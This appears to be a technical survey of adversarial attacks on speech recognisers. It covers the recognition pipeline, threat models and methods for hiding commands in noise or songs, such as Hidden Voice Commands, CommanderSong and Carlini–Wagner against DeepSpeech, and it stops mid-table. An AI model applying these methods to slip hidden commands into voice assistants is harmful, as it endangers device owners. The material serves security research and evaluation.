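# Adversarial attacks on automatic speech recognition: attacker assumptions and evaluation methods

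## How a speech recogniser works and what an attack on it is

An automatic speech recogniser is a system that converts speech into text. Dictation programs, caption services, telephone surveillance and voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa all rely on one. An adversarial attack alters a sound so that the recogniser produces the wrong text, while a person nearby hears the original words or no speech at all. For example, a person may hear only a song while a voice assistant detects a command to unlock the house.

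Researchers first studied such attacks on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work. A recogniser has more parts than an image classifier, and an attacker can exploit almost any of them. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the known attacks by the part each one exploits, from the air between loudspeaker and microphone to the language model at the end.

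### From microphone to text

When someone says "open the front door" to a voice assistant, the sound weakens as it crosses the room, bounces off the walls and mixes with other sounds. The microphone converts the changes in air pressure into a voltage. The device then samples the voltage, which means measuring it at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second for microphone speech and 8,000 for telephone speech. Quantisation rounds each measurement to an integer, which in the 16-bit format lies between −32,768 and 32,767. Sampling captures only frequencies up to half the sampling rate, so 16,000 samples a second cover frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. At that rate, a one-second command becomes a list of 16,000 integers, denoted x.

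The recogniser then cleans the audio. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes a typical sequence in which voice activity detection picks out the stretches that contain speech and a low-pass filter removes high frequencies that would only add noise. Some systems also change the sampling rate or boost the upper part of the speech range, where vowels carry less energy.

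Speech changes constantly but is roughly steady over a few hundredths of a second, so the recogniser cuts the signal into short overlapping frames. Abdullah and colleagues give 20 milliseconds as the usual length. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* uses 25 milliseconds, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, or about a hundred frames a second. At 16,000 samples a second, a 25-millisecond frame holds 400 samples. Nearly every sample falls into two or three frames, so an attacker who changes one sample changes every frame that contains it.

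For each frame the recogniser computes a discrete Fourier transform, which expresses the N samples of the frame as a sum of waves of different frequencies:

X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N), summed over n = 0, …, N − 1

Each X[k] is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of one frequency in the frame, and its phase is the position of that frequency's wave in time. The usual features keep the magnitude and drop the phase. Chen and colleagues note that human hearing is less sensitive to phase.

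The frequencies then go onto the mel scale, a scale of perceived pitch. Pairs of sounds that seem equally far apart to a listener are the same number of mels apart. A frequency of f hertz corresponds to

mel(f) = 1127 ln(1 + f/700)

which puts 1,000 Hz at 1,000 mels. The step from 100 to 200 Hz covers about 133 mels, and the equally wide step from 4,000 to 4,100 Hz only about 24. (Abdullah and colleagues print the equivalent formula with a base-10 logarithm, 2595 log₁₀, but put the strength of a component where its frequency belongs.) In practice the recogniser applies a bank of filters, narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, and adds up the energy that passes through each. It then takes the logarithm of every sum, because people notice a small change in a quiet sound more readily than in a loud one. The logarithm also makes the features less sensitive to a speaker who moves closer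 to the microphone or further away. What remains of each frame is a vector of, say, 80 or 128 numbers, the log-mel features. Many older systems add a cosine transform that removes the correlation between neighbouring numbers, and neural networks can do without it.

These steps discard information, reducing 400 samples to perhaps 80 numbers. Many different sounds must therefore have nearly the same features, including some sounds that do not resemble speech. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can start from the features of a chosen command and work backwards to a sound that has those features but no person would understand.

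The acoustic model, today a neural network, uses the features to compute a score for every possible speech unit in each short stretch of time. A unit may be a letter or a phoneme (a single distinct sound of the language). Picking the highest-scoring unit for each stretch does not give a readable word. In an example from Abdullah and colleagues, a recording of "lock" can come out as "llo-ockk" or "ll-ok-kk", depending on how the speaker drew out the sounds. A widely used training loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), adds up the probabilities of all the strings that stand for the same text. The decoder then turns the scores into text, commonly by beam search, which extends a limited number of promising partial transcripts step by step and drops the others.

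Acoustic scores alone leave many near-ties between words that sound alike. A language model, which assigns probabilities to sequences of words without reference to the audio, helps to settle them. If X now stands for the features of the whole utterance and Y for a candidate transcript, the decoder looks for a high value of

score(Y) = log P(Y | X) + λ log P_LM(Y)

where P_LM is the language model's probability and λ a weight that the developers tune on data held back from training. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Automatic Speech Recognition*, another chapter of the same textbook, add a correction for length, since most models otherwise favour short sentences. For an attacker the second term can be a nuisance: a wanted sentence that is improbable as English needs acoustic scores good enough to outweigh it. In a voice assistant one more program then interprets the text and opens the door.

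### Word error rate

The standard measure of a recogniser's mistakes is the word error rate, or WER. A scoring program lines up the output with a reference transcript so as to need the fewest edits, then counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

If the reference is "open the front door" and the recogniser outputs "open a front door now", the output contains one substitution ("a" for "the"), one insertion ("now") and no deletions. Two errors against four reference words give a WER of 50%. Because N counts only the words in the reference, WER can exceed 100% if the recogniser inserts enough words.

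The measure gives every word the same weight, so an attack's score may not reflect its effect on a command. "Open a front door now" scores 50% but would probably still open the door, while "Lock the front door" scores 25% and does the opposite of what the speaker wanted. Spelling conventions also affect the score. Evaluators usually normalise both texts before counting errors, for instance by removing "uh" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as equal, and two studies that normalise differently will report different rates for the same output.

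Recognisers also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Jurafsky and Martin give rough WERs for good systems around 2023 and 2024 of 1.4% on clearly recorded English audiobooks, 11% on telephone calls between family members, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. A WER of 30% under attack would therefore be a large increase for the audiobooks but a small one for the dinner parties.

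### Adversarial examples

Write f for the whole recogniser, so that f(x) is the text it outputs for the audio x. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as x, and submits x + δ. An untargeted attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x)

and a targeted attack succeeds if

f(x + δ) = t

for a text t that the attacker chose beforehand. In both cases a listener must still hear the original content, or no speech. Without that condition the definition would be empty, since anyone can change the transcript by replacing the recording with a different one.

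The untargeted condition is slightly ambiguous. The formula above, which Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2022) also use in *Adversarial Example Attacks against ASR Systems*, compares the output with what the recogniser produced before the perturbation. For speech recognition, Abdullah and colleagues instead require any transcript other than the correct one. The two conditions are nearly equivalent on clean audiobooks, but they differ on noisy speech because a recogniser that was already wrong meets the second condition with δ = 0.

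Targeted attacks are generally harder than untargeted ones, and some targets are harder to reach than others. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that it may be easier to turn "lock" into "clock" than into "open".

To find δ, most attackers solve an optimisation problem. In the general form that Abdullah and colleagues credit to Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on images, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

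ℓ(f(x + δ), t) + c · ‖δ‖

The loss ℓ is a number that shrinks as the output approaches the target t. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the perturbation, for example by its largest single value or by the square root of its summed squares. The constant c sets how heavily size is penalised, so raising it makes the perturbation quieter but less likely to work. In an untargeted attack, the correct text replaces t and the loss changes sign, so that the attacker pushes the output away from the correct text. Several attacks in the survey by Zhan and colleagues put a hard limit on the size of δ, in place of the penalty or alongside it. One of them applies c to the loss instead, so raising c has the opposite effect, and a reported value of c can only be interpreted alongside its formula.

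The search resembles the training of a neural network, except that the network stays fixed and the input changes. The attacker starts from x, runs the recogniser, and computes the objective and its gradient, which shows for every sample whether a slight increase or decrease would help. The attacker then changes the input slightly in that direction and repeats the process until the recogniser outputs t or the attacker gives up. Beam search has no usable gradient because it chooses between discrete alternatives. The attacker therefore has to compute the loss on something differentiable, such as the acoustic scores that enter the decoder, and then check whether the complete system outputs t, because sometimes it does not.

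Not every attack fits the formula. Some use ordinary signal processing to exploit the information that feature extraction discards, with no gradient at all. Others change the sound indirectly. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) describes an attack that adds δ to a learned representation of the speech and has a second network, a vocoder, turn the altered representation back into sound:

x_adv = V(E(x) + δ)

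where E is the encoder that produces the representation and V the vocoder. The size of this δ is a distance between representations, so nobody can compare it directly with the size of a δ added to the samples.

These methods all leave the recogniser unchanged and alter only its input at the time of use, which researchers call evasion. In a poisoning attack, someone adds altered recordings or false transcripts to the data that developers will use to train the model, so the model is compromised before anyone uses it. This requires access to the training data, which a person with only a loudspeaker does not have. Abdullah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that all existing attacks on audio systems were evasion attacks. Their statement described the literature at the time and is not evidence that poisoning a recogniser is difficult.

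### The threat model

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, a reported success rate of 90% is hard to interpret, because the reader doesn't know what the attacker was trying to do, what they knew or what access they had. Abdullah and colleagues proposed their scheme because papers on voice systems had made widely different assumptions, some of them only implicit.

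Attacks with different goals can't be compared by query count alone, where a query is one input sent to the attacked system and the answer received. In one table of published attacks, the Kenansville attack takes 15 queries and finishes in seconds, while Devil's Whisper takes 1,500 queries and 4.6 hours. Kenansville aims for any wrong transcript, whereas Devil's Whisper has to produce a chosen command.

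How an attacker can search for an adversarial input depends on what they know about the system. Abdullah and colleagues divide this knowledge following the pipeline: the task and training data, the preprocessing, the feature extraction, the model with its weights, and the decoder. An attacker who knows all of this can compute gradients directly, but one without the weights must estimate gradients from many queries or work on a surrogate model, which they can inspect and use in place of the target. Papers label these levels of knowledge from white-box to no-box, but do not all define the labels in the same way.

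An attacker's capabilities are everything the attacker can do. They include how many queries the attacker can make before the bill or the defender's suspicion grows too large. They also depend on whether the system returns only the word "lock" or also its scores, such as 90% for "lock" and 7% for "look", and on whether the attacker can submit a file or must send the sound through a telephone line or across a room. Published papers often omit these details. Of the 18 attacks on speech and speaker recognition in the table, 13 have no figure for queries. A few of those 13 work on the microphone hardware, where the count matters less, but for the rest a reader cannot tell what the attack would cost.

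Recent work can be more careful. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* states its threat model before its results. The attacker aims to cause a high error rate on the target while preserving the speech content and sound quality. The attacker has full access to a public surrogate but does not use the target when computing the adversarial audio. Each of these details affects how to interpret the error rates. The same rates would be far less impressive if the attacker could optimise on the target itself, and a reader who missed that the goal is untargeted might take them as evidence that the attacker can issue commands.

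*Hearing the Unspoken* (2026) argues in its ethics statement that identifying the risk requires establishing the conditions under which attacks succeed. Its own tests ran offline on public recordings and public pretrained models. A high success rate in those tests would be a finding about those models, so a claim about a commercial assistant would need a separate test.

### How speech differs from images

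The optimisation problem came from work on images, but three properties of speech recognition make it harder to apply the results of that work to speech.

A targeted attack on a speech recogniser has to get a whole output sequence right, whereas one on an image classifier has to produce only a single label. Chen and colleagues compare a model from Kaldi, an open-source recognition toolkit, with LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits. LeNet takes 784 pixels and chooses between ten digits, while the Kaldi model takes 8,000 samples for each second of audio and computes 8,629 scores. The comparison exaggerates the difference in input size, since an ordinary photograph has far more than 784 pixels, but the point about the output still holds. Context also influences how the recogniser transcribes each word, so the attacker has to consider all time steps together. Abdullah and colleagues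 add that the recurrent networks then common in speech recognition, which pass information from one time step to the next, make gradients unstable. This applies less to newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper, which use a different architecture, the transformer.

Much of a recogniser's feature extraction is designed by hand, including the Fourier transform, the mel filters and the logarithm, and training does not change these steps. Systems from different makers often share them, so an attack that exploits them depends less on the particular model that follows. Abdullah and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, which they describe as almost always working on raw pixels. Chen and colleagues see a smaller difference, because image systems also filter and resize their input, and attackers have exploited the resizing. Some recognisers also lack a fixed front end. Jurafsky and Martin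 describe both Whisper, which starts from log-mel features, and HuBERT, which takes raw samples and learns its own filters in seven network layers.

The optimisation problem calls for a small δ because the attacker wants a perturbation that listeners won't notice, but in audio its size can be a poor guide to whether they will. Human hearing is not linear in frequency or in power. Sounds of equal power at different frequencies do not seem equally loud, and by Abdullah and colleagues' figure, a sound must become eight times as intense to seem twice as loud. The norm ‖δ‖ treats every sample alike, so a perturbation in the silence between two words can be much more noticeable than one of the same size under a loud vowel. Many papers report a signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the original audio relative to that of the perturbation, but this doesn't measure what listeners hear either. Chen and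 colleagues concluded in 2021 that the field had no adequate measure of how people perceive an added perturbation.

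## Hybrid and CTC recognisers and the losses attackers optimise

A gradient-based attack needs a differentiable loss, and the recogniser's design determines which losses are available. According to Zhan and colleagues, hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures made speech recognition practical in the 1990s, neural networks replaced the mixtures from about 2010, and single networks that convert sound directly to text became popular around 2020. The best-known attacks on these designs appeared between 2016 and 2018. Their success rates were measured on particular versions of three open-source recognisers, Sphinx, Kaldi and DeepSpeech, and are weak evidence about the systems people use now.

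### Gaussian mixtures and Hidden Voice Commands

A recogniser looks for the text Y with the highest probability P(Y | X), given the features X. Older systems reversed this probability with Bayes' theorem:

P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X)

The acoustic model supplies P(X | Y), the probability that someone who says Y produces the features X. The language model supplies P(Y). The remaining term, P(X), is the same for every candidate text, so the recogniser can ignore it when ranking them. (Zhan and colleagues write that P(X) equals 1, which is not true in general and which the argument does not require.)

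The acoustic model in these systems is a hidden Markov model, or HMM. It treats speech as a walk through a series of states, typically three for each phoneme. In every frame the speaker is in one state and then either stays there or moves on. The states are hidden because the recogniser has only the features to go by, but each state has its own probability distribution over the features it tends to produce. For one particular sequence of states s₁, s₂, …, the model computes

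P(X, s | Y) = Π P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁) · P(xᵢ | sᵢ), multiplied over all frames i

The first factor is the probability of staying in the same state or moving to the next, and the second measures how well frame i fits its state. The decoder searches for the words whose states give the highest product, taking the language model into account.

CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser from Carnegie Mellon University, represents each frame as 39 numbers. Thirteen are cepstral coefficients, which are log-mel features after the cosine transform. The other 26 measure how fast the coefficients change and how fast that rate changes. Sphinx models P(xᵢ | sᵢ) with a Gaussian mixture, an average of eight bell-shaped distributions over the 39 dimensions. Each distribution has a mean and a standard deviation for every dimension but no term for correlations between dimensions. Chen and colleagues note that such models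 handle correlated inputs poorly, which is why the cosine transform came into use alongside them.

In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) worked backwards from the features of a command to a sound that people would hear as noise, instead of adding a perturbation to an existing recording. The attack works because feature extraction discards some of the information in the audio.

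Carlini and colleagues' first method requires no knowledge of the model. It computes the features of a spoken command, turns them back into sound with some noise added, and tests the result on the recogniser and on a person. They tried it on Google's speech recognition on two phones. The phones recognised 95% of the obfuscated versions of "OK Google", while 22% of listeners' transcripts had the right meaning, against 89% for the normal recording. For "call 911", the phones recognised 40% of the obfuscated versions, but 94% of listeners' transcripts were right, more than for the normal recording. The researchers had chosen that version because they thought people would not understand it, and they concede they were wrong.

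An attacker with full knowledge of Sphinx can replace this trial and error with a gradient. Carlini and colleagues first minimised the squared distance between the features of the new sound and those of a recorded command, but did no better than before. Matching the features of one recording is needlessly strict because many other feature sequences lead to the same words, so they targeted a sequence of HMM states instead.

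Carlini and colleagues converted the command into phonemes and then into HMM states, allowing about four frames per phoneme where natural speech has a dozen or so. This shortening affects an HMM much less than it affects listeners. The target for each frame was the mean of one of the state's eight Gaussians. An attacker cannot set all 39 numbers in the target freely, since 26 of them are differences between the coefficients of neighbouring frames. These differences are linear in the coefficients, and the logarithm of a Gaussian is a negative squared distance, so finding the best 13 coefficients is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. They solved it for each of the eight Gaussians and kept the best result. They then used gradient descent to search for sound samples with those coefficients. Each frame held 410 samples and shared 250 with the previous frame, which left 160 to choose.

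The attack on Sphinx worked through the command one frame at a time because the decoder keeps only the 100 best partial paths. A sound that scores badly at the start drops out before the end, even if it would have scored best overall.

For the main test, the researchers spent 32 hours of computation making a version of "okay google, take a picture" that would still be recognised when played aloud. They played it 100 times half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx recognised it 82 times. Listeners transcribed commands made this way, and the researchers judged that one of the 377 transcripts had the right meaning, compared with 74% for normal speech. Because all 100 trials used the same sound, the 82% does not estimate how often the method would succeed with a new command.

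### Hybrid recognisers and CommanderSong

A hybrid recogniser keeps the HMM but replaces the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network. For each frame x the network outputs the probability of every state s, P(s | x). The HMM requires the reverse, so the recogniser applies Bayes' theorem again:

P(x | s) = P(s | x) · P(x) / P(s)

P(x) is the same for all states within a frame, so in practice the recogniser divides the network's output for each state by how common that state is. Replacing Gaussian mixtures with a network made recognisers more accurate. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (Huynh, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2022) lists word error rates of 21.2% for a Gaussian system and 14.2% for a hybrid on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic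 Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* that the change also helped attackers, because a network has far more parameters than a set of mixtures and therefore more blind spots. This is plausible, but they did not test it against a Gaussian system.

In Kaldi, an attacker can differentiate the network's scores but not the graph search that follows, which combines the scores with a pronunciation dictionary and a language model to pick the best path. The attacker therefore has to express the target as an alignment, which lists the state that should score highest in each frame. The same text can have many alignments, since "open the door" can take one second or two and can start early or late. The attacker must choose one of them before optimising.

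Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, hid commands in songs and took the alignment from a spoken version of the command. They ran the speech through Kaldi and noted the most probable output label in each frame. In their example, the first vowel of "Echo" corresponds to label 6383 once and then label 5760 nine times. Let b be the sequence of labels for the command, and g(x) the sequence of top-scoring labels for the song x. Their objective is to find the δ that minimises

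‖g(x + δ) − b‖₁ subject to |δ(t)| ≤ l at every time t

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and l limits the change to any one sample.

Gradient descent cannot optimise this formula as written. Because g picks the highest-scoring label, a slight change in the sound usually leaves the label unchanged, and the gradient is zero. The labels are also arbitrary numbers, so label 5760 need not sound more like 5761 than like 6383. A working attack has to differentiate the network's scores for the labels in b, a step the formula omits.

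Yuan and colleagues also shortened b by removing repeated frames, so that the attack altered less of the song. They estimated that people need six or more frames to identify a phoneme, while most recognisers need three or four.

Yuan and colleagues combined 12 commands with 26 songs and gave the files directly to Kaldi. The success rate was 100% for every command, at signal-to-noise ratios from 14 to 18.6 dB. This rate is the share of a command's words that Kaldi got right. A rate of 100% therefore means the whole command was recognised, but the lower rates they report for songs played through the air are not the share of commands that worked. The number of songs they produced is a little unclear, because they mention more than 200 but putting every command in every song would make 312. They also gave several of the songs to DeepSpeech, which has no HMM states, and it decoded none of the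 commands correctly.

Schönherr and colleagues measured how much the choice of alignment matters. They also attacked Kaldi, using recordings of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*, and restricted the perturbation mostly to places where louder sound masks it. When they divided each recording equally among the states of the target text, the word error rate was 64.29%. They computed this rate against the target text, so a lower value is better for the attacker. When they instead used forced alignment, a Kaldi procedure that finds the timing at which a text's states best fit a recording, the rate fell to 36.43% and the perturbation became less audible by their measure. A poor alignment is mainly a problem for an attacker who has to be quiet, because equal division had already brought the rate down to 1.43% when they allowed perturbations of any loudness.

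The length of the recording also limits how much text an attacker can hide in it. In the same study, the error rate was lowest at about four phonemes of target text per second of audio and rose clearly when there were more phonemes per second.

Schönherr and colleagues also set out how to carry the gradient from the network's scores back to the sound samples. Each step of their feature extraction has a simple derivative. Framing multiplies the samples by fixed weights, the Fourier transform is a weighted sum, and the squared magnitude and the logarithm are elementary functions. With χ for the features and F for the network's output, the chain rule gives

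∂L/∂x = ∂L/∂F · ∂F/∂χ · ∂χ/∂x

where L is the loss. The attacker can then adjust the samples directly and has no need to choose target features and search for a sound that matches them, as Carlini and colleagues had done. The derivative of the logarithm is one divided by the energy at the frequency in question, so a given change in energy has the most effect on the features where the original sound is weakest.

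### How CTC adds up alignments

Alignments also make hybrid networks harder for developers to train, because every frame needs a state label. Developers usually get these labels from a Gaussian system that they have to train first. With connectionist temporal classification, they can train the network on just recordings and plain transcripts.

DeepSpeech is a recogniser of this kind. The version that researchers attacked divides the audio into 50 frames a second and, for each frame, outputs a probability for every letter, the space and the blank, a special symbol meaning that no character belongs there. To turn a sequence of one symbol per frame into text, the decoder first merges identical neighbours and then deletes the blanks. Two frames of "l" in a row therefore give one "l", but an "l", a blank and another "l" give "ll", because the blank is still there when the decoder merges neighbours.

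Many sequences reduce to the same text, and CTC adds up their probabilities. If π is a sequence that reduces to Y and pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability of its symbol in frame i, then

P(Y | X) = Σ Π pᵢ(πᵢ), summed over all such π and multiplied over all frames i

and the loss is −log P(Y | X).

Suppose a recording has three frames, the only symbols are "a" and the blank (written –), and the target text is "a". The table gives the probabilities of the eight possible sequences when the probability of "a" in every frame is 0.3 and when it is 0.6.

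| Sequence | Text | p(a) = 0.3 | p(a) = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a – – | a | 0.147 | 0.096 |
| – a – | a | 0.147 | 0.096 |
| – – a | a | 0.147 | 0.096 |
| a a – | a | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| – a a | a | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| a a a | a | 0.027 | 0.216 |
| a – a | aa | 0.063 | 0.144 |
| – – – | (empty) | 0.343 | 0.064 |

The first six rows add up to 0.594 when p(a) is 0.3 and to 0.792 when it is 0.6. With natural logarithms, the loss falls from 0.52 to 0.23. An attacker can therefore lower the loss by raising the probability of "a", without deciding which frame the letter should occupy.

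The gradient also shows where a change would help most. If "a" has probability 0.3 in every frame, raising it by 0.01 in the middle frame alone adds about 0.0058 to the probability of the text "a", while the same increase in the first or last frame adds 0.0028. The outer frames help less because an "a" at each end with a blank between gives "aa".

The example also shows that a low CTC loss doesn't guarantee that a particular decoder will produce the target. A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame. At 0.3, that symbol is the blank in every frame, so the decoder outputs nothing, even though "a" is the most probable text. A beam search that adds up the probabilities of sequences with the same text would output "a".

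A real sentence has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming efficiently computes the sum of their probabilities. This sum is differentiable with respect to the probabilities in every frame. According to *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (2019), this property lets an attacker work on individual characters throughout the recording.

Because the formula multiplies the frames' probabilities, it treats the symbols in different frames as independent of each other, given the audio. Huynh and colleagues point out that a CTC network therefore cannot learn a language model of its own. In their table, one CTC recogniser has an error rate on *Wall Street Journal* speech of 27.3% without linguistic information and 8.2% with a language model based on three-word sequences. The CTC loss does not include a separate language model of this kind.

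### Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the CTC loss to make DeepSpeech transcribe ordinary recordings as sentences of their choice. To find the quietest δ for which the output is exactly the target t, they minimised

‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t) subject to dBₓ(δ) ≤ τ

where ‖δ‖₂² is the sum of the squared changes, ℓ is the CTC loss, c is the weight on that loss, and dBₓ(δ) compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the recording. Once they had a δ that worked, they lowered the limit τ and continued from there, until they found no further solution. They used a limit because minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate. The 2019 paper on perceptual attacks has a simpler version, which minimises the loss alone while keeping ‖δ‖₂ below a fixed bound.

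A CTC loss of zero would mean that the target has a probability of 1, but an attack can succeed at a much higher loss. In an example that Carlini and Wagner traced, the output matched the target only when the loss was below 10. With natural logarithms, a loss of 10 is a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Such a small probability can be enough because the rest is spread over an enormous number of other texts.

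They tested the attack on the first 100 recordings in the test set of Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. For each recording they picked ten incorrect transcripts at random, leaving out any that the recording was too short to produce, and counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly. The attack succeeded for every pair. The mean distortion was −31 dB on their peak-based scale, with a 95% interval of −15 to −45 dB. Each additional character in the target added about 0.1 dB of distortion. One example took about an hour to compute on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per example when they computed ten at once.

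The search needed up to 5,000 steps per example. A single step along the sign of the gradient, a common method for attacking images, could cause some error in the transcript but could not produce a chosen sentence.

Carlini and Wagner then tried to make the perturbation quieter. The CTC loss keeps rewarding the attacker for making an "A" more like an "A" even when the decoder already outputs it, which wastes distortion. They took the alignment π from a first successful attack, held it fixed, and gave frame i the loss

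max(max f(s) − f(πᵢ), 0), where the inner maximum is over all symbols s other than πᵢ

with f(s) for the network's score for s in that frame. This loss is zero as soon as the wanted symbol leads. (Carlini and Wagner print the difference the other way round, which would penalise the wanted symbol for leading and contradicts their description in words.) They also gave each frame its own weight, since some characters are harder to produce than others.

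The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, but these examples are certain to produce the target only with a greedy decoder, which is weaker than beam search. With beam search, the output was often closer to the target than to the original sentence but did not match the target.

The size of the perturbation needed varied with the target. Making DeepSpeech output nothing took less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as speech took −20 dB on average. At −18 dB, the attack could make DeepSpeech output 50 characters a second, its maximum at one symbol per frame.

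Carlini and Wagner assumed complete knowledge of the model and submitted the audio as files. They report that the examples stopped working after playback through a loudspeaker, and therefore call them a limited real-world threat. They left open whether one perturbation could work on every recording and whether an example made for one recogniser would work on another. Slight random noise defeated the quietest examples, although they could make examples that tolerated such noise by allowing about 10 dB more distortion. In their conclusion, they write more broadly of turning any waveform into any transcription. Their experiment supports this for the recordings and targets they sampled, on one model, but their own limit of 50 characters a second means the claim is not literally true.

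### Houdini and the word error rate

An untargeted attacker may want a high word error rate (WER), and the CTC loss is only a stand-in for it. WER has no useful gradient because a slight change in the sound usually leaves the transcript unchanged, and the WER jumps when a word changes. *Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017) proposed a loss that includes the WER and still has a gradient.

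Let y be the correct text, ŷ the text that the recogniser outputs, and g(y) and g(ŷ) the scores it gives them. For a CTC model, each score comes from a sum over all the alignments of the text. The Houdini loss is

P[g(y) − g(ŷ) < γ] · WER(ŷ, y)

where γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first factor is the probability that γ exceeds the difference between the scores. If the scores are equal, it is 0.5. If the wrong text leads by 1, it is 0.84, and as the lead grows it approaches 1, so the whole loss approaches the WER. In the example of "open the front door" and "open a front door now", where the WER is 50%, a lead of 1 gives a Houdini loss of 42%.

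Only the first factor has a gradient. With respect to g(ŷ) the gradient of the loss is

(1/√(2π)) · exp(−(g(y) − g(ŷ))²/2) · WER(ŷ, y)

and with respect to g(y) it is the same with a minus sign. An attacker who follows it raises the score of the wrong text and lowers that of the correct one. The WER acts as a fixed weight that makes the push stronger when the wrong text contains more errors. The attacker never has to differentiate the WER itself.

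This approach has two practical difficulties. First, if the recogniser's transcript is already correct, ŷ equals y, so the WER is zero and the gradient vanishes. Cisse and colleagues therefore allow the attacker to substitute another text for ŷ, and in their untargeted speech experiment they used "Forty Two" for every recording. Second, the exponential shrinks quickly as the scores move apart, falling to about 0.01 at a difference of 3. Cisse and colleagues expect the difference to be small for a trained network, but that is an assumption about the model under attack.

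An experiment on 2,620 segments of clean audiobook speech from LibriSpeech compared Houdini with the CTC loss, using a network similar to DeepSpeech 2 with a normal WER of 12%. At the smallest perturbation size, the CTC attack raised the WER to 20%. Houdini's result was 2.3 times as high, or about 46%. The CTC attack therefore added 8 percentage points to the normal WER and Houdini added roughly 34, about four times as many.

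Houdini was less successful with chosen targets. When the target sounded similar to the original, the output moved towards it but never matched it in the examples that Cisse and colleagues print. For the target "a green thank saint frenzier", the network produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded very different, the output was wrong but not necessarily like the target. They concluded that targeted attacks were much harder on speech recognisers than on vision systems. About six months later, Carlini and Wagner reported exact matches for every randomly chosen target. The two studies used different models as well as different losses, so comparing them does not show how much of the improvement came from the loss.

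## Attention decoders, pretrained encoders and Whisper

A CTC network scores each frame without using the text it has already output. Most newer recognisers do use that text, so each piece of output influences the next. This makes some attacks easier but can cause others to fail in a new way.

### Transducers and attention decoders

The recurrent neural network transducer (RNN-T) adds a prediction network and a joint network to the kind of encoder that CTC uses. The prediction network processes the text output so far, and the joint network combines the result with the encoder's features for the current frame to score every symbol. If the highest-scoring symbol is the blank, the recogniser moves on to the next frame. Otherwise it adds the symbol to the transcript and stays on the same frame, so one frame can produce several symbols. Zhan and colleagues describe the prediction network as a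 language model inside the recogniser.

Transducer training sums the probabilities of all alignments, as CTC does, so an attacker can still optimise a loss that doesn't fix when each token is output. But an early change in the output affects the scores of everything after it. The transducer also must process every frame, so an attacker who wants a short transcript has to keep it from transcribing the rest of the speech.

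Listen, Attend and Spell, or LAS, doesn't work frame by frame. An encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors h₁, …, h_T. Before each output token (a word or a piece of one), an attention mechanism gives every vector a weight, and the decoder works from the weighted average

c_m = Σ α_{m,i} · hᵢ, summed over i, where the weights α_{m,i} add up to 1

The probability of a text is then a simple product:

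P(Y | X) = Π P(y_m | y₁, …, y_{m−1}, X), multiplied over all tokens m

The last token is a special end symbol, and the decoder stops when it produces one. An attacker needs no alignment, because the loss is just the sum of the negative log-probabilities of the target's tokens. The decoder also does not have to use the whole recording, so a perturbation that attracts most of the attention weight and triggers an early end symbol can leave the rest of the speech untranscribed.

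Transformer and Conformer are types of layer, and a recogniser built from either can have any of these decoders. Unlike a recurrent network, a Transformer layer computes each frame's vector from those of all the other frames at once. A Conformer adds convolutions, which are better at picking up local patterns. In both, a change to one part of a recording can directly affect how the model encodes a distant part.

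It is unclear whether Transformer recognisers are easier to attack than recurrent ones. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran a version of Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack on 100 LibriSpeech recordings. It succeeded every time against two Transformer recognisers, at average signal-to-noise ratios of 37 and 40 dB. Against recurrent versions, it succeeded 66% and 91% of the time and needed much louder perturbations, with ratios of 14 and 23 dB. But the Transformers were harder to attack with projected gradient descent (PGD), an untargeted attack that repeatedly increases the loss and shrinks the perturbation δ whenever it exceeds a fixed size. Olivier and Raj could not explain the reversal.

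### Why an attack can fail when the model decodes freely

To compute the loss for a target t, the attacker supplies the target text to the decoder, and the model scores each token given the target tokens before it. This is called teacher forcing, and developers train the decoder in the same way. In use, however, the decoder continues from its own output. If it gets the first token wrong, the high probabilities that the attacker achieved for the later tokens may no longer apply, because they were computed with the correct first token.

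Suppose the target is "call home" followed by the end symbol, and an attacker has two candidate perturbations. With perturbation A, a word other than "call" has a probability of 0.5 at the first position.

| Perturbation | P(call) | P(home, after "call") | P(end, after "call home") | Mean loss | Greedy output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.31 | starts with the other word |
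| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 | call home |

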